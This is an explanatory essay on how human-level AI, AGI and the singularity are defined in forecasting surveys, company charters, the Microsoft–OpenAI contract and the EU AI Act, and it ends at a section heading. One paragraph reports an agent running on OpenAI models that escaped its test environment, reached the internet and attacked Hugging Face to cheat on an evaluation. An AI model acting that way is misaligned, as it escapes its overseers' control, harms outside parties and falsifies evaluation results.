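# Human-level AI and the first-order and second-order technological singularity

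## What human-level AI and the singularity are

Human-level AI is AI that performs as well as people over some stated range of tasks. The technological singularity is a predicted turning point at which technology, usually AI, changes human life so fast or so deeply that past experience becomes a poor guide to the future. Many writers expect human-level AI to bring about the singularity, but the two are distinct, and much of the argument over whether either has arrived comes from confusing them.

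### Tasks, baselines and forecasts

A narrow AI system does one job. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts. A general system works across many kinds of tasks, including some that its designers never prepared it for. EBSCO's reference article *Technological singularity* uses the older names "weak" and "strong" AI for the same division, where strong AI can work out its own solution to an unfamiliar problem. Generality comes in degrees. A present-day language model can draft a contract, write software and explain a proof, so it is far more general than Deep Blue, but it may still do badly at things most people find easy.

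A task here means a piece of work specific enough that someone can judge the result, such as deciding whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. "Medicine" is too broad to be a task. A human baseline is how well a particular group of people performs the same task under conditions the researcher must state, such as how long they had and what tools they could use.

Whether an AI system counts as "human-level" depends heavily on which people it is compared with. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* gives two examples. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to measure how well an AI system picks up new skills, people generally score close to 100%, while the best model's score was 30.2% in late July 2026. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Miles Brundage instead listed ten tasks that a system should do as well as the best human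 experts before anyone calls it generally intelligent, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Hardly anyone could do even one of those tasks, and surely nobody could do all ten. A system could therefore outperform almost everyone and still fall short of "human level" on this list, whereas a system that falls short on ARC-AGI is failing at puzzles almost everyone can solve.

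This vagueness becomes a problem once a forecaster attaches a date. Suppose two people bet in 2020 on whether human-level AI would exist by the end of 2026. Unless they had written down the tasks, the people to compare against, the score required and who would judge, both could now claim to have won. Operationalising a concept means turning it into a test whose result different observers would agree on. A forecast that skips this step is hard to prove wrong, so people learn little from it.

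Even when people agree on the result of a test, the test may measure the wrong thing. In the game that Alan Turing described in 1950, a machine passes if a person exchanging typed messages with it takes it for a human. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that this is "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence", and that the standard for passing shifts as what it takes to convince people changes.

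Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks at about human level or above, and many writers use it as a synonym for human-level AI. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A handful of systems that automated freight, customer service and drug discovery might transform an economy without any of them being general, while an AGI that cost a million dollars an hour to run might transform very little. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds humans, or even large organisations of humans, in nearly all intellectual tasks.

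### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function's value grows without limit or is undefined. For example, y = 1/x is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but it is undefined at x = 0 because division by zero has no meaning. A quantity that changes over time can also have a singularity. If it equals 1/(T − t), where t is the current time and T is a fixed date, it passes every finite bound before T.

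Anything that grows exponentially has a finite size on any given date. If it doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. A strict mathematical singularity in technology would therefore need faster than exponential growth.

The term "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The only record of the conversation is a one-sentence paraphrase, which does not mention intelligent machines and leaves unclear which man chose the word "singularity". In the letters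 of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1957), Ulam described his first draft as "written in haste", though he had time to revise it. Later authors have tended to present the sentence as von Neumann's own words, which the obituary does not support.

"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. In any neighbourhood of such a point, however small, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value instead of simply growing to infinity. If the phrase had this meaning in the conversation, which can only be a guess, it suggests a future with no settled direction rather than one of unlimited growth.

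Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, tied the word "singularity" to intelligence. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones by one of four routes: a single computer, a large network that "wakes up", a very close link between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. Those minds would then drive progress and speed it up. He saw no obvious reason why they would not create still greater minds, in even less time. The statistician I. J. Good had called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Since people's models of the future assume a world run by human minds, the models would fail at that point.

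Vinge supported this by comparing humans with animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can imagine a situation and try out actions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind running such simulations much faster would surpass humans roughly as much as humans surpassed animals.

The last step, from greater minds to a failure of prediction, is weaker than it seems. A beginner playing a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can predict losing. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* makes a similar point with a nuclear bomb wired to a random radioactive trigger, which would clearly be devastating even though nobody can predict when it will go off. So we may be able to predict some broad features of a future with superhuman intelligence, but not the details.

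The essay is also ambiguous about whether the singularity is the arrival of superhuman ability or a runaway process, which matters for everything later. Vinge thought von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress, and wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Later in the essay, he refers to "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". He expected one to follow closely on the other, so he didn't need to choose between them.

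The essay's forecast has a similar gap, because it dates the event without defining it precisely. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Under one of the four routes, people count as superhuman once their link to a computer is intimate enough, and elsewhere the essay suggests that a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Vinge plainly did not think that the singularity had already happened by 1993, but the essay gives no criterion that rules this out.

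Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did most to popularize the term, defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. The definition appears in the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, available as The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005). Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate rises from twice the 2000 rate in the first decade to 1,024 times in the tenth, the total is 20,460 years, close to his figure.

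A "year of progress" is harder to define. Kurzweil's evidence is a set of charts that plot the time between successive milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, and the gaps shrink steadily. To answer the charge of having picked convenient events, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists by different compilers and got the same trend. That helps somewhat, but all the compilers lived in the recent past, and people remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones, so we would expect the gaps to shrink somewhat even if progress were not accelerating.

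A definition by speed also doesn't pick out a date. An exponential curve has no point where growth turns explosive, although Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that progress was nearing such a point, the "knee of the curve". Something that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold over any ten years, and where the knee appears on a graph depends on the scale of the axes. Seth made the same objection to more recent claims in comments to Live Science. From any point on the curve, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat, so feeling that we are at a critical moment is not evidence that we are.

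In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil calls the word "singularity" a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical change with their present level of intelligence. He has never claimed that anything becomes infinite. He expects people to keep up by merging with AI around 2045, his date for the singularity. He has long predicted human-level AI for about 2029, some sixteen years earlier.

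### A level or a process

Ulam, Vinge and Kurzweil described different things. Ulam's sentence is about a limit to how far human affairs can continue in a familiar form. Vinge's essay is about a level of intelligence that would make the future unpredictable, and Kurzweil's book is about a rate of change. Any of these could occur without the others. Technology might accelerate for decades under human direction without any superhuman mind. Vinge considered that case and thought it would bring a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. A superhuman machine might exist but be too slow or too expensive to speed anything up. A large war could make the future unpredictable without AI.

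The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The Alignment Forum's entry on the subject attributes them to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. The schools partly conflict. Kurzweil assumes that technology follows smooth curves and extends them to predict when future developments will occur, but Vinge thought nobody could do this past the critical point.

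In ordinary use, people mix these senses. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, cited Vinge for the idea that the singularity is the moment when AI pushes science to a pace that humans struggle to follow. This defines the singularity by speed, although Vinge put superhuman minds first. According to Transpolitica, the training organisation Singularity University uses the word even more loosely, for more or less any rapid disruption by a new technology, such as the replacement of film by digital photography.

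In *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, Hoque finds that Vinge and Kurzweil both describe an intelligence that surpasses our own, followed by an acceleration that it causes. Hoque draws two questions from this. The first is whether AI systems are reaching or surpassing human abilities, and a claim that they have reached this level is a claim of a first-order singularity. The second is whether a self-reinforcing cycle has begun, in which AI produces and improves further AI. A claim that this cycle is under way without human labour is a claim of a second-order singularity.

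In July 2026, people disagreed about whether the singularity had arrived. An agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, whether he agreed. Jackson accepted that the models had crossed a boundary, but he did not think the singularity had arrived, because the models were pursuing a task that humans had given them, OpenAI could still shut them down, and they had not set their own goals or shown that they could sustain themselves.

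The two men disagree about what the word requires, though apparently not about what the models did. Altman has described a gradual transformation that begins while people are still in charge and daily life looks normal, whereas Jackson wants to see an independent machine. Neither is quite the same as self-improvement, since an AI system with no goals of its own could still design a better successor because someone told it to. Marcus complained in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that none of the executives making such claims had defined what they meant. The first thing to settle about any such claim is whether it means that AI has reached a certain level or that AI has begun to drive its own progress.

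## How forecasters define human-level AI

Forecasters have had to define human-level AI more precisely than most people, because a predicted date is useless unless it is clear what event it refers to. Their definitions differ on which tasks count, which humans a machine must match, whether it must also be cheap, and whether anyone must be using it. The wording of a question can shift the answers by decades.

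### From jobs to tasks

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, suggested in 2005 that an "employment test" should replace the Turing test. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the proposal. To pass, AI programs must be able to do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and the fraction of those jobs they can do measures progress. Nilsson's examples, given in a set of lecture slides, include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and roofer's helper. Some of these jobs require physical work, so software alone could not pass.

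One test of human-level AI measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, using standards employers already apply to people. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by economically valuable work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) rates the test as more demanding than the "robot college student test", which a robot passes by enrolling at a university, taking classes as humans do and earning a degree. The problem is that the score depends on whether one counts occupations or workers. If machines could do 300 out of 1,000 occupations, and those 300 employed two-thirds of all workers, the score would be 30% by occupation but 67% by worker.

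The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts about a similar idea in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, as a machine that equals or outperforms a typical human in most professions. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050. "Most" is a much weaker requirement than "all", and "typical human" is ambiguous. A typical human can't do surgery, so presumably they meant a typical surgeon. The sample was also unusual. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI, a specialised subfield.

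AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, kept the name HLMI but defined it more strictly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports its first survey of machine-learning researchers, in which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In later versions, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the machines don't have to be in use. But if there is even one other task that machines can't do both better and more cheaply, HLMI doesn't exist. A system that drafted better contracts than any lawyer but cost twice a lawyer's fee would not be enough. The definition doesn't specify whether "human workers" means average workers or the best ones.

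*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, uses a more exact definition that is easier to meet. Machines must do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. The tasks are those in O*NET, a database of occupations, so a researcher could in principle check them one by one. The definition has no cost condition, and machines need only do the tasks "collectively", so a large collection of narrow systems would qualify.

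The 2019 survey asked about an easier target than AI Impacts' surveys did, but it did not get an earlier date. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives the 2019 survey's median date as 2060. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey for AI that can do every task, and more cheaply than humans. The surveys reached different people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many respondents answer a general question about when AI will be as good as humans and pay little attention to the percentages and conditions.

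### Two questions, 69 years apart

The best evidence that wording matters comes from AI Impacts' own surveys. In October 2023 the group surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 1,714 of them answered the HLMI question. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% date was thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

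Another 774 respondents answered a question about full automation of labour. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour occurs when this is true of all occupations. The instructions about juries and feasibility were the same. Their average probability estimate reached 50% in 2116.

These dates are very hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could remain. A consistent forecaster should put full automation at about the same time as HLMI, or a little before, yet the respondents put it 69 years after. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups can't have differed much in their general optimism.

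Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason but point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expects a world war, or a long ban on AI research, could therefore give a later date for full automation without contradiction. But this could explain most of the gap only if many researchers thought a very long disruption quite likely.

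The other difference is that respondents asked about full automation first had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and say when that would happen. The people who got the HLMI question did none of this. People can easily agree that machines will do "every task" in a few decades without picturing any of the difficult ones. Once they have picked the hardest job they can think of and dated it, they can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. In an earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the largest group of answers was computer and mathematical occupations, ahead of science and healthcare.

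That version also suggests that respondents may have misread the question. They may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or assumed that full automation meant employers replacing their staff. The second mistake appears even in a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which states that the full-automation estimate requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey told respondents that deployment was not required.

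A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the probability of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Answers in both formats are points on the same probability curve, but the date for a 50% chance was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. The published figure of 2047 combines the answers from both formats.

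Many AI researchers seem to work out a date on the spot rather than report one they had already settled on, and the wording of the question influences their answer. Changes between surveys are more informative than any single date because the wording stayed nearly constant. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Respondents had changed their minds, possibly because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

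Critics have often attacked the survey on other grounds, mainly that few people replied. Grace (2025) answers in *FAQ* that the 15% response rate is normal or high for a survey of this size, that the invitations were vague about the topic, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. These are good answers to the worry that the respondents were unrepresentative, but they don't address the 69-year gap, which would remain even if every researcher in the field had replied. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

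The 2023 results are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and Grace described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by May 2026. The dates of 2047 and 2116 are therefore best read as what researchers thought shortly after ChatGPT appeared.

### Deciding that it has arrived

Unlike surveys, forecasting sites score their users' answers, so they need events that someone can later declare to have happened. On Metaculus (2023), for example, users forecast when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, meaning "a single unified software system" that passes a short list of tests, including a Turing test, SAT mathematics and learning an old Atari game.

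On the same site, Barnett (2020) posed a harder version, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions. It must also answer questions across many fields, write programs, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Each task must be one that at least some humans can do.

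Unlike HLMI, the Metaculus question has no cost condition and doesn't mention employment, so a system could meet its criteria without being able to do most jobs. It also requires a single system to pass every test, so a collection of specialised machines that together outperformed all human workers would count as HLMI but would not resolve the question. Fixed tests are easier to judge than "every task", but their writers have to guess years ahead which tests will still seem to matter. Because AI ability is uneven, a system may pass all of them and still fail at things the writers took for granted.

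According to *Futures with Digital Minds*, the median forecast for the harder question moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. In October 2025, the median was October 2033 for the harder question and 15 August 2027 for the weaker one, so the medians for two questions about "general AI" on the same site were about six years apart. By early December 2026, Metaculus showed 15 April 2030 for the harder question, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

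The Forecasting Research Institute has tried using majority agreement among a panel as the test for whether AGI exists. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the year they expect this if it happens.

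The institute's criteria for the panel define AGI as a commercially available system that exceeds the 2025 performance of the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. These criteria are unusually precise, but a footnote on the same page describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile in a profession with a million members.

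AGI could meet LEAP's main criteria before any occupation is fully automatable, because the system may fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in every job, and people would still have to do those. Someone could therefore expect LEAP's AGI in 2035 and full automation of labour in 2116 without contradiction. Giving the same two dates for AI Impacts' HLMI and full automation of labour would be contradictory.

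The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Because these dates assume that a majority will agree before 2100, an expert who held the median view on both points would think AGI only 40% likely by 2050 (80% of 50%). On the same assumption, the experts put the chance at 75% by 2065, which makes the overall chance 60%. That expert would therefore expect AGI to become as likely as not between 2050 and 2065.

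Leaving the decision to a panel avoids the great expense of testing a system on thousands of tasks in every office occupation. Panellists can also consider evidence that nobody foresaw when the question was written, and they can recognise when a system has passed a test by some trick. But forecasters are then predicting the panel's opinion. If a system met the criteria in 2035 but half the panel disagreed until 2039, the recorded date would be 2039. A majority could also accept a system that falls short of the criteria. The result also depends on who is on the panel at the time, and few of today's members will be there for a vote in the 2090s.

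A dispute over an earlier wave shows how easily people mistake a forecast of opinion for a forecast of events. Panellists had considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, and the institute reported a 28% chance of the slow one. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that 28% was at most the chance that the slow scenario would match reality better than the other two, which is a weaker claim than saying it would come true. The institute agreed to correct the wording. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal made the related point that a forecast of what panellists will say is not a probability of the event itself. A forecaster who is certain that 30% of a panel will choose the slow scenario should give it no chance of winning a majority. Wave 8 avoids confusing the expected share with a probability by asking for the probability of a majority,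 but it still uses the majority's opinion as a proxy for the event.

The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. In the same wave, experts forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, which runs this benchmark, measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

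### Effects and narrower milestones

Holden Karnofsky, while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effect on society rather than by comparison with humans. His colleague Ajeya Cotra forecast its arrival from trends in computing power. That effect may well be what matters to someone deciding how to prepare for AI, but it depends on laws, prices and how quickly firms reorganise as well as on the technology. It is also hard to tell that the definition has been met until later, just as people living in 1790 would have had trouble saying whether they were in an industrial revolution.

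The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead uses narrow milestones inside AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the first, the automated coder, as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would give up its human software engineers rather than the AI. Because the definition compares losing the AI with losing the engineers, it doesn't need to list every task a software engineer does, and it accounts for quality, speed and cost together. But no company is likely to face this choice, so outsiders would have to infer the answer from surveys and productivity figures.

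One of their methods for dating this milestone extrapolates "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. The uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting figures, which come partly from AI company employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

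The authors' overall forecasts below also drew on other methods. All three assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

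The three worked from the same definition and much of the same evidence, yet their 90% dates are up to forty years apart. Individual forecasts have also changed quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026.

In November the group shortened its forecasts again, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focus on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. It is reached roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

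Neither milestone is human-level AI in the usual sense, because a system could transform AI research and still be very bad at nursing or contract law. The group's broader milestone for human-level AI is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The November update also describes it as able to automate all white-collar work, so it isn't clear how much physical skill it needs. The group puts the chance that it will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

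Differences in definition don't explain the gap between this forecast and LEAP's 2050. LEAP's bar is lower in most respects: the 90th percentile instead of the top experts, and 90% of non-physical tasks instead of virtually all tasks. LEAP does add a price limit and a vote, and its panellists answered six months earlier without assuming that nobody slows down. Those differences might account for a few years. The rest of the gap is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

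### One system, three verdicts

Here are the main definitions side by side.

| Definition | Tasks | Human baseline | Cost condition | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Jobs that people ordinarily do | Acceptable work in the job | None | Not required |
| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Most professions | Typical human | None | Not required |
| AI Impacts' HLMI | Every task | Human workers, not specified further | Cheaper than workers | Not required |
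| AI Impacts' full automation of labour | Every occupation | Human workers, not specified further | Cheaper than workers | Not required |
| HLMI in *Forecasting AI Progress* | Over 90% of tasks in O*NET | Median person paid to do the task in 2019 | None | Not required |
| Metaculus' harder question | A fixed set of tests, one of them physical | Varies by test | None | Public announcement only |
| LEAP's AGI | 90% of non-physical tasks in each office-type occupation | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | At most five times human cost | Must be on sale |
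| Transformative AI | None specified | None | None | Required in practice |
| Automated coder | Software engineering at the leading AI company | The company's own engineers | Part of the company's choice | Not required outside the company |

In a hypothetical case, a company starts selling an AI system that works entirely through a computer and can't control a robot. In every office occupation, it outperforms 19 out of 20 professionals on 93% of the tasks, but it costs three times as much as employing a person to do the same work.

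This system is AGI by LEAP's criteria, because it is on sale, beats the 90th percentile on more than 90% of the tasks, and is priced within the limit. The panel would still have to accept the 93% figure and agree that the criteria are met. The system is not HLMI by AI Impacts' definition, because it costs more than the workers it would replace, can't do 7% of office tasks well enough, and can't wire a house. Nobody can yet say whether it is transformative AI, because that depends on how firms use it. At three times the cost of a person, firms might buy it only for work where they can't find staff, and the economy would carry on much as before. They might also use it to speed up drug development or chip design so much that the price hardly mattered.

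A change in price alone can change whether a system counts as AGI by LEAP's criteria. If the company charged six times the cost of a person, the system would no longer qualify, even though it could do the same work. Charging a tenth of the cost of a person would not make the system HLMI, because it still couldn't wire the house.

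## Definitions in company charters, contracts and laws

A bad definition of human-level AI can spoil a forecast, but in a contract or a law it can lead to someone losing billions of dollars or, under one recent proposal, spending twenty years in prison. Someone also has to decide whether a given system meets the definition, and the people who know the system best usually stand to gain or lose a lot of money from that decision.

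### OpenAI's charter

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" raises the same question as Nilsson's employment test, whether to count occupations or workers. The definition is also hard to apply because economic value depends on prices. Once machines translate documents for almost nothing, translation makes up a smaller share of the total value of work, and work that machines can't do makes up a larger one. AI could therefore take over one kind of work after another and still fall short of "most" at current prices. Valuing all work at the prices of a fixed year would solve this, but the charter doesn't specify one.

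The definition also changes as people repeat it. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. The word "cognitive" excludes physical work such as roofing and cleaning, and "as well as" means the system only has to match people, not outperform them. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), Google's definition makes both changes and also drops economic value. Fletcher and Khan call such company definitions political instruments because each one draws attention to some abilities and away from others.

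In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was careful enough and what its chances were. It would be very hard to show that OpenAI had broken this promise, because informed people can easily disagree about the chances. The AI Futures Project's forecasters disagreed even about the automated coder, a much better defined milestone than AGI.

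### The AGI clause

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in return for access to its technology. OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's rights would stop at AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording through seven years of announcements. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

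OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, describe this as a decision for OpenAI's board. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft had built Copilot and other products on OpenAI's models, so a vote by OpenAI's board could have damaged a large part of Microsoft's business. According to Fletcher and Khan, Musk's filings in his lawsuit against OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI, which would have put them outside Microsoft's licence.

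In December 2024 the news site The Information reported another test, from a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an extra condition on top of outperforming humans. OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029, so Microsoft seemed safe from an AGI declaration for years.

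Profit is a very poor measure of intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion by selling advertisements beside a fairly ordinary chatbot, while a laboratory that kept a superhuman system for its own research might earn nothing from it. A profit threshold makes more sense as a contract term, since it stops OpenAI from cutting investors off before they have received their return. But "ability to generate" is ambiguous, because it could mean profits already in the accounts or a convincing forecast of future ones.

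In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The new agreement also reduced the effect of such a declaration, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. But the share of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft still depended on the panel's verdict. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts that share at about 20%. If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year, a verdict of AGI would eventually save it $10 billion a year.

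A panel is better than letting OpenAI judge its own claim. As announced, though, the panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could reject a false declaration but do nothing if OpenAI reached AGI and didn't declare it. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant.

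Fletcher and Khan argue that a threshold like this may reward delay, vagueness about what systems can do, and gradual changes in the definition. The two chief executives' public remarks fit this concern. According to Reuters, Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hardly noticed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed AGI milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the real test. Altman's low standard would have favoured OpenAI, and Nadella's very high one Microsoft. Both men may sincerely hold these views, but a judge would want the decision made by someone without a stake in it.

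In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later, on 27 April, the companies replaced most of what depended on AGI with dates, as Microsoft set out:

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
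| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until verified AGI or 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until verified AGI | To 2030, with a total cap |
| Selling access to OpenAI's models through other clouds | Mostly barred until AGI | Allowed |

The payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* more cautiously calls the phrase "an apparent reference" to the clause. Willison is probably right about the payments and the licence, but the announcement only summarises the contract, and other terms may still depend on AGI.

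Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane strikes. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what a vaguely worded bond covered. Newer bonds tend to use triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place, though a calendar date is even easier to check.

The same column cites a report that part of Amazon's investment could still depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. That would be consistent with Altman's statement that the company no longer makes deals that stop at AGI, since this payment would start at AGI. OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would "define what that means" at that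 point.

### The EU's general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many different products. "Competently" sets some minimum standard, but the Act doesn't define it by comparison with any group of people. A model could qualify by writing usable letters, summaries and computer code, even if most professionals could do these tasks better.

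Developers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which depends mainly on whether it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act judges these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, not with people. It presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), but the developer can argue that its model is an exception.

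### AGI and superintelligence in American texts

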